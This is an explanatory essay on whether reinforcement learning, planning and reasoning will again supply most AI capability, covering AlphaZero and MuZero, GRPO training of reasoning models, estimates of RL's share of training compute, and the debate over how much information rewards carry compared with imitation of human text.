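# Will planning, reinforcement learning and reasoning become the main AI capabilities again after the generative-model wave?

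## What the question asks and the methods it concerns

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a higher reward. Planning is a related method in which a program works out the consequences of actions before choosing one. Together they produced the best-known AI systems of the 2010s, above all AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. From about 2020, generative models became the leading AI systems, especially large language models, which learn to produce text like that written by people. These models proved useful for far more things than any game-playing program. Some researchers now forecast that RL, planning and problem solving will again supply the main capabilities of AI. Whether they are right depends partly on evidence and partly on what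 "main" and "again" mean, since each can be read in more than one way.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, engineers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust its weights (its internal numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They do this by minimizing a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalized most. To write, the model draws a token at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

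Training a model to predict text is a form of imitation learning. The training signal comes from what people wrote, so the model gets no extra reward for producing something better. This method can still produce capable models, because predicting text well requires knowledge. For example, a model that has learned some mathematics can more easily predict the last line of a proof. The method needs no simulator, score or goal, only text, which is plentiful on the internet.

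### Learning from reward

RL starts from an agent, the program that acts, and an environment in which it acts. In the standard formulation, which Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, lays out, time runs in steps. At step t the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

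return = r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. A reward ten steps away keeps about 39% of its weight at γ = 0.9 and about 91% at γ = 0.99, so a higher γ makes the agent more far-sighted. For tasks that always end, such as a board game, γ can be 1.

Rewards often come late. A chess program gets no reward until the game ends, so it has none to guide its moves during play. Most RL methods therefore also estimate a value function, which gives the return the agent can expect from a given state if it keeps following its policy. A good value function lets the program judge its current position before the game ends. Barto notes that with a perfect value function and an accurate model of each action's immediate effects, an agent could play optimally by looking only one step ahead.

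Unlike an example to imitate, a reward scores the action the agent took but doesn't show which action would have been best. So the agent has to try different actions, including ones that look worse, and work out which of its many decisions led to a success. This takes a lot of practice. Human examples don't limit the agent, though, so it may find moves that nobody has played.

### Planning with a world model

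A world model predicts what will happen next if the agent takes a given action. An agent with such a model can test actions without taking them, usually by search, which means comparing many possible action sequences to find a good one. The agent has to learn the model unless it is given one, as in chess, where the rules specify exactly what each move does.

In the lecture *Thoughts on Reinforcement Learning for AI*, Precup observed that researchers use the word "planning" for two different things. An agent may look ahead to revise its current decision, or it may use a model during learning to improve its value estimates and then act without looking ahead. A system can therefore depend heavily on planning in training but do little of it in use, which makes it harder than one would expect to say whether the system plans.

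### AlphaZero, step by step

DeepMind's AlphaZero combines all of these parts. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a value, which is a guess at the final result. The network's weights start out random, so its first guesses are useless.

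Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which in training consists of 800 simulations. Each simulation follows one path from the current position through a tree of possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far or that the search has seldom tried. The network then evaluates the position at the end of the path, and this value enters the average for every move along it. After 800 simulations, each available move's share of the visits becomes its new probability. These probabilities are usually better than the network's own because they take into account what happens next.

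Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the network gives move A 60% and move B 10%. The search finds that A loses a piece four moves later, and ends up spending 80 simulations on A and 600 on B. The search probabilities are then 10% for A and 75% for B. The program picks its move from them, plays the game out against itself in this way, and records the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training then changes the network to reduce

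(z − v)² − Σ π(a)·log p(a) + a small penalty on large weights,

where v is the value the network predicted, p(a) its probability for move a, and π(a) the search's probability for that move. The first term pulls the value towards the actual result and the second pulls the network's instincts towards the conclusions of the search. The improved network guides the next search, which is stronger as a result, and the loop goes round again.

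The second term has the same form as the loss that trains a language model. AlphaZero also learns by imitation, in a sense, but it imitates a stronger version of itself. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and its successor MuZero, described the general principle in Sequoia Capital's interview *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou* as improving a policy, training the original to match the improved version, and repeating the process. Tree search is one way to make the improvement. The principle isn't limited to board games, but it requires a reliable way to tell better from worse.

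In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but its learned judgement let it search far more selectively.

### The two waves

The first wave began in 2013 with DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. AlphaGo followed in 2016. Its policy network first learned to predict the moves of human professionals, then improved by playing against itself. In 2017, AlphaZero learned without human games.

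MuZero did not need to be given the rules either. Earlier planners needed to know in advance how their environment worked, which kept them out of robotics and industrial control. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that learns a world model predicting only the reward, policy and value that the search needs. The model's internal state does not have to resemble a board or a screen. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari games. On Atari, extra search during play brought only slight gains, which levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the system did well even when it took moves straight from its policy network. By then the policy seems to have absorbed most of the benefit of search, which is Precup's second kind of planning. The same year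 AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, reached the top human league in the strategy game StarCraft II. Like AlphaGo, it first learned from records of human play.

The second wave came from language models. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate, answer questions and write simple programs when given a few examples in its prompt. ChatGPT brought such models to the public in late 2022, and the much stronger GPT-4 followed in 2023. Researchers quickly turned to these models. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator (2026) counted the paper titles that mention large language models in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.

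RL lost its place partly because it needed so much practice. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, while a person playing ten games a day for sixty years would play about 220,000. MuZero's Atari record took 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of continuous play at sixty frames a second. Only a simulator can provide that much experience, and Antonoglou told Sequoia Capital that a perfect simulator is very hard to write for messy real-world problems. MuZero could plan without a perfect simulator, but it still practised in one.

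Silver and colleagues used the same general algorithm for each game but trained a separate network each time, and the skills learned through all this practice did not carry over. The shogi network cannot play Go well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). A language model, by contrast, was middling at a huge range of tasks, which made it more useful for most purposes.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that RL agents never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined ones, so the field "largely discarded" the approach in favour of more general agents. Silver and Sutton think the field thereby lost a system's ability to discover knowledge for itself, as AlphaZero did when it found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. David Silver led the AlphaGo work and Richard Sutton is a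 founder of modern RL. Both have spent their careers on RL and are arguing for its revival, so they are likely to feel the loss strongly. But their historical point is sound, and it explains why anyone would want the older methods back.

"Discarded" is a little strong, though, because RL stayed in use in robotics, where engineers can train a controller in a physics simulator and then move it onto the machine. RL also contributed to the success of chatbots. A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering helpfully. To make its answers more helpful, developers use RL from human feedback. They ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as the reward for RL on the first. ChatGPT's version used PPO, an algorithm that, as Antonoglou points out, researchers had developed on Atari games and simulated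 bodies. RL's role had still shrunk to adjusting the behaviour of systems that got most of their knowledge elsewhere.

### Three readings of the forecast

The most modest version of the forecast is a *return as a training stage*, in which RL after pretraining becomes a large and standard part of building the strongest models. This could be true even if pretraining still supplied nearly everything the models know. Confirming it requires only evidence that developers run such a stage at scale and that it clearly improves their models.

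A *return as the main source of ability* is a larger claim. It means that most of the strongest systems' ability comes from RL, planning or search, even if those systems start as language models. This is much harder to test, because it requires separating what RL added from what the model could already do.

In the boldest reading, a *return as a replacement*, agents that learn mainly from their own experience or plan with learned world models displace language models as the leading kind of AI. Silver and Sutton come close to this when they predict that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems". But they also allow that an agent might use a language model's computations as part of its planning, so their forecast could be read as replacing the training data more than the model.

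People who seem to disagree about the forecast are sometimes defending different readings of it. Those who say the return has already happened point to reasoning models, which are language models trained largely by RL to work through a problem at length before answering. These models settle the modest reading but leave the other two open. Others say that models still learn most of their abilities by imitation, because a reward carries far less information than a page of text. They reject the middle reading but can accept the modest one. Only advocates of experiential agents and of learned world models need the boldest reading, and they disagree about what the replacement will be.

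### Four measures of "main"

The most concrete measure is *share of training compute*, the fraction of the computation used to build a system that goes into RL. It can mislead, because RL is inherently compute-intensive. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to generate games and 64 second-generation chips to train the network. A high share may mean that RL contributes a lot, or only that generating experience takes a lot of compute. Developers also do not always publish the figure.

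*Share of ability explained* is closer to what most people mean. We could try to measure it by removing a stage of training and seeing how much worse the system gets, but the stages depend on one another, so there is no neutral way to divide the credit. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of problems after pretraining alone and 80% after pretraining and RL, while RL from a random network solves none. Removing RL lowers the score by 60 points and removing pretraining lowers it by 80, so the two "contributions" add up to 140 points out of 80. Silver and Sutton's leading example, DeepMind's formal mathematics system AlphaProof, has the same problem. It saw about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by RL. Self-generated proofs make up 99.9% of the total, but we can't tell from that how far the system would have got without the human proofs.

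Judging by *which method the strongest systems use* avoids the arithmetic and is easy when the methods exclude each other, as they did when AlphaZero played Stockfish, which used a hand-built evaluation. This test works for the replacement reading, because one can check whether the leading systems contain a pretrained language model. It does not help much with the weaker readings, because a system that uses both methods counts for both sides.

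*Research attention* is the measure with the best public data, but it is also the furthest from capability. Silver and Sutton draw a curve of RL's share of the field's effort and computation, which is high in the years of AlphaGo, low in the years of GPT-3 and then rises again, but they label it a sketch. The statistics website Paper Copilot counts the most common keywords in submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In its *ICLR 2020 Venue Overview*, "reinforcement learning", with and without capitals, appears 227 times among 2,594 submissions, or 8.8%. The count is 206 among 3,014, or 6.8%, in the *ICLR 2021 Venue Overview*, and 1,200 among 19,809, or 6.1%, in the *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*. RL submissions grew about fivefold in six years, while total submissions grew more than sevenfold.

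*The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) gives RL a larger role, calling RL and robotics together the dominant and fastest-growing field at NeurIPS, another top conference. It gives no counts and combines two fields. In Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, the same keywords come to 277 of 5,526 papers, or 5%. Part of the gap may come from the keyword method, which misses papers that train a language model by RL but are listed under "reasoning" or "alignment". The true share in 2026 is therefore probably higher than 6%, by an unknown amount. Such undercounting is a less likely explanation for the low share in 2020, when fewer than one submission in ten carried the RL keyword, even though AlphaZero, MuZero and AlphaStar were all recent. RL dominated the headlines of the 2010s but never made up most of the field, so if it became the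 main method now, on this measure at least, it would be for the first time.

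## The view that the return has already happened inside language models

Some researchers think the forecast came true around 2024, when developers began to apply RL on a large scale to language models that could already read, write and do some mathematics. The change was easy to miss from outside because the products still looked like chatbots. In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "RL finally works" and, more precisely, that it "finally generalizes". Yao meant that a single recipe could now handle software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics, operating a computer with mouse and keyboard, and answering questions at length. He thought most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea a year earlier.

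### Why RL needed language first

Yao divides an RL system into an algorithm, an environment and priors, meaning whatever the agent knows before training begins. For decades researchers worked almost entirely on the algorithm. OpenAI then tried to build better environments, aiming to turn the internet and the computer into a kind of game. Its agents became very good at the video game Dota and learned to control a robotic hand, but they never came close to using a computer or navigating the web. Agents that worked in one domain also didn't transfer to another. According to Yao, the agents lacked priors, which pretraining on text later supplied.

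Pretraining wasn't enough by itself, though. Soon after GPT-2 came out in 2019, Yao used it to build CALM, an agent that played text adventure games. CALM needed millions of RL steps to improve at a single game and then could not play a new one. People do much better at unfamiliar games because, Yao argues, they can stop and think. A player with no weapon in a dangerous dungeon might reason that a locked chest could contain one, and go and open it. Yao therefore wanted to include thinking among an agent's possible actions.

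In standard RL theory, adding thoughts to the actions an agent can choose looks like a terrible idea. Yao compares it to choosing between two boxes, one of which holds $1 million while the other is empty. A random choice is worth $500,000 on average, but if someone adds a million empty boxes, that average falls to about a dollar. Thoughts resemble the empty boxes because they are unlimited and none earns a reward directly. But a pretrained model has learned from human writing which thoughts are likely to be useful, so it doesn't choose them at random. This knowledge carries over to games it has never seen. Yao apologises for not fully explaining why this works, and the box comparison is more an intuition than a theory.

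Yao gives RL less credit than the essay's slogan suggests. Yao concludes that the algorithm "might be the most trivial part" and that the priors, perhaps the most important part, can come from a process unrelated to RL. Someone who thinks imitation supplies most of a language model's ability could agree with both claims. Yao explains well why RL began to work on open-ended tasks when it did, but does not show that RL is the main source of ability.

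### One round of training, step by step

The RL that changed language models mostly uses rewards that a program can check. Developers collect tasks such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with tests to pass. Unlike RL from human feedback, this method needs no model of people's preferences. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. DeepSeek used it for its R1 model (Patel and Kourabi, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

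The model receives a problem and writes a group of attempts, say eight. The attempts differ because the model draws its tokens at random. A checker scores each one, here 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. GRPO then turns the scores into advantages, which measure how each attempt did compared with its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. A success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65.

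Training then raises the probability of every token in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the failures, in proportion to these numbers. For each token it increases

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where A is the attempt's advantage and ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. The clip function keeps ρ within a narrow band. With ε = 0.2, there is no further benefit in making a token from a successful attempt more than 20% likelier, which prevents one lucky group from changing the model too much. The original version also includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The updated model then writes new attempts at new problems, and the process repeats.

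PPO, the older algorithm behind ChatGPT, relies on a value function, which for a language model usually means training another large network. GRPO avoids this by using the mean score of a group of answers to the same prompt.

GRPO resembles pretraining in that both adjust the probability of the next token in a given text. In GRPO, the model writes the text itself, and the outcome determines whether to raise or lower those probabilities and by how much. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a correct solution of 10,000 tokens includes a pointless detour of 500, training reinforces the detour too. Training can separate useful steps from useless ones only over many attempts, because useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures.

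When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by it.) A model can therefore learn only from problems that it solves sometimes but not always. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts will contain no success about 92% of the time, and a group of 64 about 53% of the time. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, even a group of 64 will almost always contain no success. Yao's point about priors applies here, because a network with random weights would essentially never write a correct solution to an olympiad problem, so RL would have nothing to reinforce.

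Tasks of the right difficulty have to be prepared. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks, gets them from GitHub, the code-sharing site. It starts with 450,000 changes that programmers proposed to real projects. It keeps a change only if at least one test fails before the programmer's fix, all such tests pass after it, and nothing else breaks. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remain, or less than 5%. DeepSeek used a similar number of coding tasks from GitHub (24,667) to train its V3.2 model.

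### From o1 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI reported that, with one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI published little about the method. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, describes it as fine-tuning on examples of reasoning followed by RL on the model's chain of thought. Epoch AI stresses that the gains did not require much more training compute.

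In January 2025 DeepSeek published its own training recipe and the weights of two models. It trained the more revealing one, R1-Zero, from its pretrained model V3-Base without the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions. DeepSeek asked the model to write its reasoning and then its answer between set markers, and used the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO to reward correct answers and following the format. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with one attempt per problem, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts. During training, its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek did not reward length, and it began to go back and check its own steps.

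This result rules out the explanation that reasoning models merely copy the long solutions developers show them in fine-tuning. It doesn't rule out a contribution from pretraining, since V3-Base had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics. R1-Zero's solutions were unpleasant to read and sometimes mixed languages. To make the finished R1, which scored 79.8%, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on several thousand readable examples and then alternated RL with more fine-tuning.

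Other developers followed quickly. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, from a course by Nathan Lambert, notes that the recipe for the large models in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family mirrors R1's multi-stage recipe. By the end of 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was calling RL with checkable rewards the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a review quoted by Willison (2025). Karpathy wrote that models trained this way learn on their own to break problems into steps and to move back and forth between strategies. If so, some planning has returned along with RL, though it happens in written text and needs no separate search program.

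The leading developers now treat RL as routine but say little about how much they use. In its 2026 safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI stated that its reasoning models "are trained to reason through reinforcement learning", the same words it used for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the announcement of its next generation, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" for a model that scores 98% on a set of research-level mathematics problems, but gives no breakdown of compute. Developers' purchases are clearer evidence of their investment in RL. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen companies that build RL environments. They also report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites, often at about $20,000 each, for its agents to practise on.

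RL has clearly returned as a training stage, which is the modest reading of the forecast. Kourabi and Patel go further and argue that major gains in capability now come from using more compute for RL. That makes it important to know how much compute RL takes.

### RL's share of training compute

Reinforcement learning (RL) used very little compute at first. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that before reasoning models, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company's spending on RL was still small, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for "huge gains". Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) quotes this and adds that OpenAI used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1,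 which came out only four months earlier. That comparison almost certainly refers to the RL stage.

Developers have since published a few figures. *Introducing Composer 1.5*, from Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that the company scaled up RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training (everything after pretraining) took more compute than pretraining the base model. DeepSeek has said that its post-training budget for V3.2 was more than 10% of its pretraining budget, and xAI described the RL for its 2025 model Grok 4 as running at the scale of pretraining. Most other figures are outside estimates.

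| Model | RL or post-training compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate from published details |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | under 1% | Epoch AI's estimate from disclosed chip-hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | probably under 5% | Kourabi and Patel, who give no source |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | about 5% | Kourabi and Patel, who give no source |
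| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | over 10% | the developer's statement |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | roughly equal | the developer's statement |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | over 100% | the developer's statement |

These are ratios to pretraining, so 20% in the table means about 17% of the total, and anything over 100% means more than half.

Epoch AI's figure for R1 is probably too high. It implies a cost of about $1 million, but when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3-Base into R1 at $294,000, or 147,000 chip-hours. That is about 5% of the roughly 2.8 million chip-hours it had earlier reported for V3. Estimates for secretive companies should have wide error bars, since even this careful estimate for an unusually open one was probably off by a factor of four.

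The tiny numbers at the top of the table are misleading for a different reason. Microsoft and Nvidia first fine-tuned their models on solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Their models learned by imitation the reasoning skills that OpenAI and DeepSeek had used RL to develop, and their totals don't include that earlier RL.

Cursor's ratio, at the other extreme, depends on the size of its base model, which it didn't disclose. With a small enough base, a company can pass 100% on a budget that is tiny by OpenAI's standards. Still, Composer 1.5 is useful evidence, because Cursor held pretraining fixed and the model kept improving on the company's own benchmark of real coding problems as RL increased. For the next version, Cursor did more pretraining as well. *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush, 2026) describes training the open model Kimi K2.5 further on code before large-scale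 RL. Cursor found that better pretraining led to better results after RL. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, repeats a second-hand guess that about 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own post-training.

OpenAI may have run a similar experiment on a much larger scale. Kourabi and Patel report that it built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress at the leading laboratory came from post-training alone, which would be the best evidence for the larger claim. But they give no source, and Epoch AI thinks o3 may have been built on the newer GPT-4.1. The broader pattern of gains from post-training is easier to support. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 very likely used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training.

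Circumstances partly explain that emphasis. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) explains that OpenAI didn't have enough chips for another hundredfold increase in pretraining, while reasoning training offered comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, said that pretraining was not dead, only on hold until the returns on reasoning level out. Kourabi and Patel also think OpenAI had problems with pretraining, which it has since fixed. Because pretraining stood still while reasoning training grew quickly, reasoning training will look like the source of all the progress in that period.

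No leading laboratory except xAI has given a rough figure for RL's share of the training of its best models, so the numbers in circulation are guesses. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026), the safety researcher Steven Byrnes at first recalled a share above 50%. A commenter replied with an AI model's guess of about 20%, based on public information. Byrnes then adopted 20% and said that the source of the higher figure was "definitely not" reliable. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that more than half of the training work at Scale AI, a data supplier, now involves RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This shows what AI companies are ordering, but it doesn't measure how much compute laboratories use for RL.

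Even an exact figure would depend on the method of counting. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, because the model spends much of the time writing attempts. If RL accounts for 20% of the arithmetic but uses chips half as efficiently, it accounts for 33% of the cost. The paper also estimates that the final training runs of released models made up only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research, and nobody outside the company knows how much of that was for RL.

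### What a share of compute can and cannot prove

Byrnes argues that even if RL takes half the compute, it could still account for very little of what the model learns. An attempt thousands of tokens long may receive only a single pass or fail, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token. Ord (2025), in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, estimates that RL provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining. Byrnes reckons that, with figures like these, half the compute might supply only 0.01% of the information.

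A commenter asked why companies would spend so much on RL if it is so inefficient. Byrnes replied that RL makes a small change that greatly improves the things companies care about, and that the only known cheaper way to get that change is to copy a model that already has it. This answer is reasonable, but it weakens the argument from information, because if a small change can matter that much, counting bits is no better a measure of ability than counting chips. Another commenter noted that a working RL algorithm takes only about 500 lines of code, so a general skill such as reasoning might also take up very little information while being far more useful than a large collection of facts.

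We also can't infer from a company's RL budget how much of a model's ability came from RL and how much from pretraining. A company will move money into RL for as long as the next dollar buys more improvement there than it would in pretraining. A large RL budget is therefore evidence only that RL is a good investment for a company that has already done an enormous amount of pretraining.

RL can also have a large effect when it is a small share of training spending. In an illustration by Epoch AI, $2 million of reasoning training lets a developer cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million without losing performance. RL then accounts for only 9% of the total cost but replaces $180 million of pretraining. R1-Zero is a real example. By DeepSeek's accounting, about $200,000 of RL raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0%, starting from V3-Base, which had cost more than $5 million. Compute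 figures can't show whether RL created that ability or made an existing one reliable, because that depends on what V3-Base could already do with enough attempts.

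## The view that learning from human text still supplies most of the ability

Some researchers think that base models like V3-Base can, given enough tries, already solve many of the problems that reasoning models solve, and that RL mainly makes them reliable. On this view, language models still learn most of what they can do by imitating human text.

The idea is older than ChatGPT. In a 2016 conference talk, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, compared intelligence to a cake. Predicting raw data, such as the next frames of a video, was the cake, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and RL was the cherry. LeCun's reason was that an occasional reward gives a system a few bits to learn from, while a video gives it millions.

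Byrnes made a similar case about reasoning models in July 2026, comparing RL to an elephant and imitation to Mount Everest. AlphaZero started from nothing and within days surpassed what chess and Go players had worked out over centuries. A language model instead learns what people have already worked out, and RL then makes comparatively small changes. Byrnes adds that companies still pay for human-written examples and that models' reasoning still reads much like human writing. Byrnes also argues that mathematicians can quickly follow AI results, such as the one on the unit distance conjecture, because these use concepts they already have. This last point is weaker than it looks, because most discoveries by human mathematicians also rearrange familiar ideas around one small new one.

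### How many bits a reward carries

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Pretraining repeatedly gives the model the correct next token, and picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, roughly the size of GPT-4's, takes at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. Toby Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains that the real figure is lower because some tokens are much more common than others, which reduces it to about 11 bits, and because a well-trained model can guess a good deal from context. Ord estimates that each token offers about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

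A pass-or-fail reward gives at most 1 bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. If the model writes 10,000 tokens before the reward, it learns at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than 3 bits. An agent on a long software task may write a million tokens per attempt, which makes the gap a hundred times larger.

RL reaches the full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information per attempt is

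−p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

At a success rate of 1% this comes to about 0.08 bits, and at 0.1% to about 0.01. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this point with the example of an untrained model completing "The sky is". In pretraining, the model is given the next word, "blue", whereas in RL it would learn only that "halcyon" was wrong, then that "serendipity" was wrong, and so on through a vocabulary of 100,000.

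Patel also concluded that RL provides more information than pretraining once the model succeeds more than half the time. That can't be right, because feedback on whether one guess is correct never provides more information than the correct answer does. Suppose a model assigns three possible tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Seeing the correct token provides 1.49 bits on average. If the model instead guesses a token according to those probabilities and receives only whether the guess was right, the feedback provides about 0.91 bits on average.

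The argument applies to RL that scores a whole attempt with one number, which is the kind developers use on language models. AlphaZero learned far more from each game than who won, because at every position its search produced a full set of move probabilities for the network to match.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either method. He adds that partial credit could raise RL's limit somewhat, and that much of the information in pretraining is of very little use, such as the exact wording of a hastily written comment on a discussion board.

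### Counting bits of selection

Byrnes suggests another way to divide the credit, based on a model's chance of completing a task instead of the training signal. Each doubling of that chance counts as one bit of selection. If RL raises the chance from 0.1% to 90%, that is a 900-fold increase, or log₂(900) ≈ 10 bits.

Getting to 0.1% took far more selection. If a task's only correct answer is one particular string of 20 tokens, an untrained network that chooses evenly among 100,000 tokens has one chance in 10⁵ of getting each token right, and a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing the whole answer. Raising that chance to 0.1%, or 10⁻³, takes about 322 bits. With these numbers, which are invented but not unreasonable, imitation supplies 97% of the selection.

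However, the measure is biased against whichever stage of training comes last. Most of the 322 bits go on ruling out gibberish, and those same bits would count towards every task that involves writing, so the last stage will look small even if it teaches the model something that no person knows. A few bits can also make a large difference. Raising the reliability of a single step from 90% to 99.9% adds only 0.15 bits, but a task made of 100 such steps then succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 0.003%. Byrnes agrees that the last ten bits can make the difference between a useless model and a useful one. Bits of selection are good evidence that RL could not have started without pretraining, but poor evidence of how much each contributed to a model's usefulness.

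### Why so few bits can do so much

Two days after Byrnes's essay appeared, the AI researcher Beren Millidge discussed why RL on language models is fast in practice, even though it should be very slow judged by bits per token. RL can take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred to a few thousand training steps. Sometimes ten steps bring a clear gain, while ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing.

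Millidge's explanation is that most of the bits in pretraining have little to do with the ability the developer wants. A page of worked mathematics contains an argument, but also the writer's notation, phrasing and punctuation. Pretraining teaches the model to predict all of it, which dilutes the training signal for solving the problem. A reward carries at most one bit, but that bit is about what the developer wants.

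This also explains why RL needs a strong base. A few well-aimed bits are enough to correct a model that can almost do the task, but far too few to teach it English. RL from scratch has to teach everything using the same limited signal, which is why Atari agents needed years of play. Developers therefore often add mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on examples that resemble the coming tasks, so that the model sometimes succeeds before RL begins. Byrnes regards Millidge's account as complementary to his own. Both describe RL as a small but valuable change to a model built by imitation, and they don't seem to conflict on any factual claim.

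Millidge supports the explanation by comparing RL with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts. Imitation corrects the model at every token, so it would bring faster improvement if the number of bits were what mattered, but Millidge says it works less well than RL. *RL in Name Only*, however, reports that repeatedly fine-tuning small Qwen and Llama models on their own attempts worked about as well as GRPO on grade-school mathematics and a number puzzle called Countdown. The results may differ because this fine-tuning used failures as well as successes. The paper also argues that GRPO is in effect supervised learning steered by outcomes, because it spreads one reward evenly over every token. If so, the distinction between imitation and RL is less clear than this debate assumes.

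An experiment on summarizing text shows that training a model on its own attempts can help even when it adds no information. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, two models of the same size started from the same checkpoint and used the same human preferences. One learned from the preferences directly. The other learned from new summaries it had written, ranked by a reward model trained on the preferences. In principle, this indirect method can only lose information. Yet with 1.4-billion-parameter models, it produced summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human ones 56% of the time, against 50% for direct training. According to the paper, the best-supported explanation is that recognizing a good answer is simpler than writing one. Once training has found a simple rule for judging answers, it only has to search the much smaller set of policies that do well by that rule.

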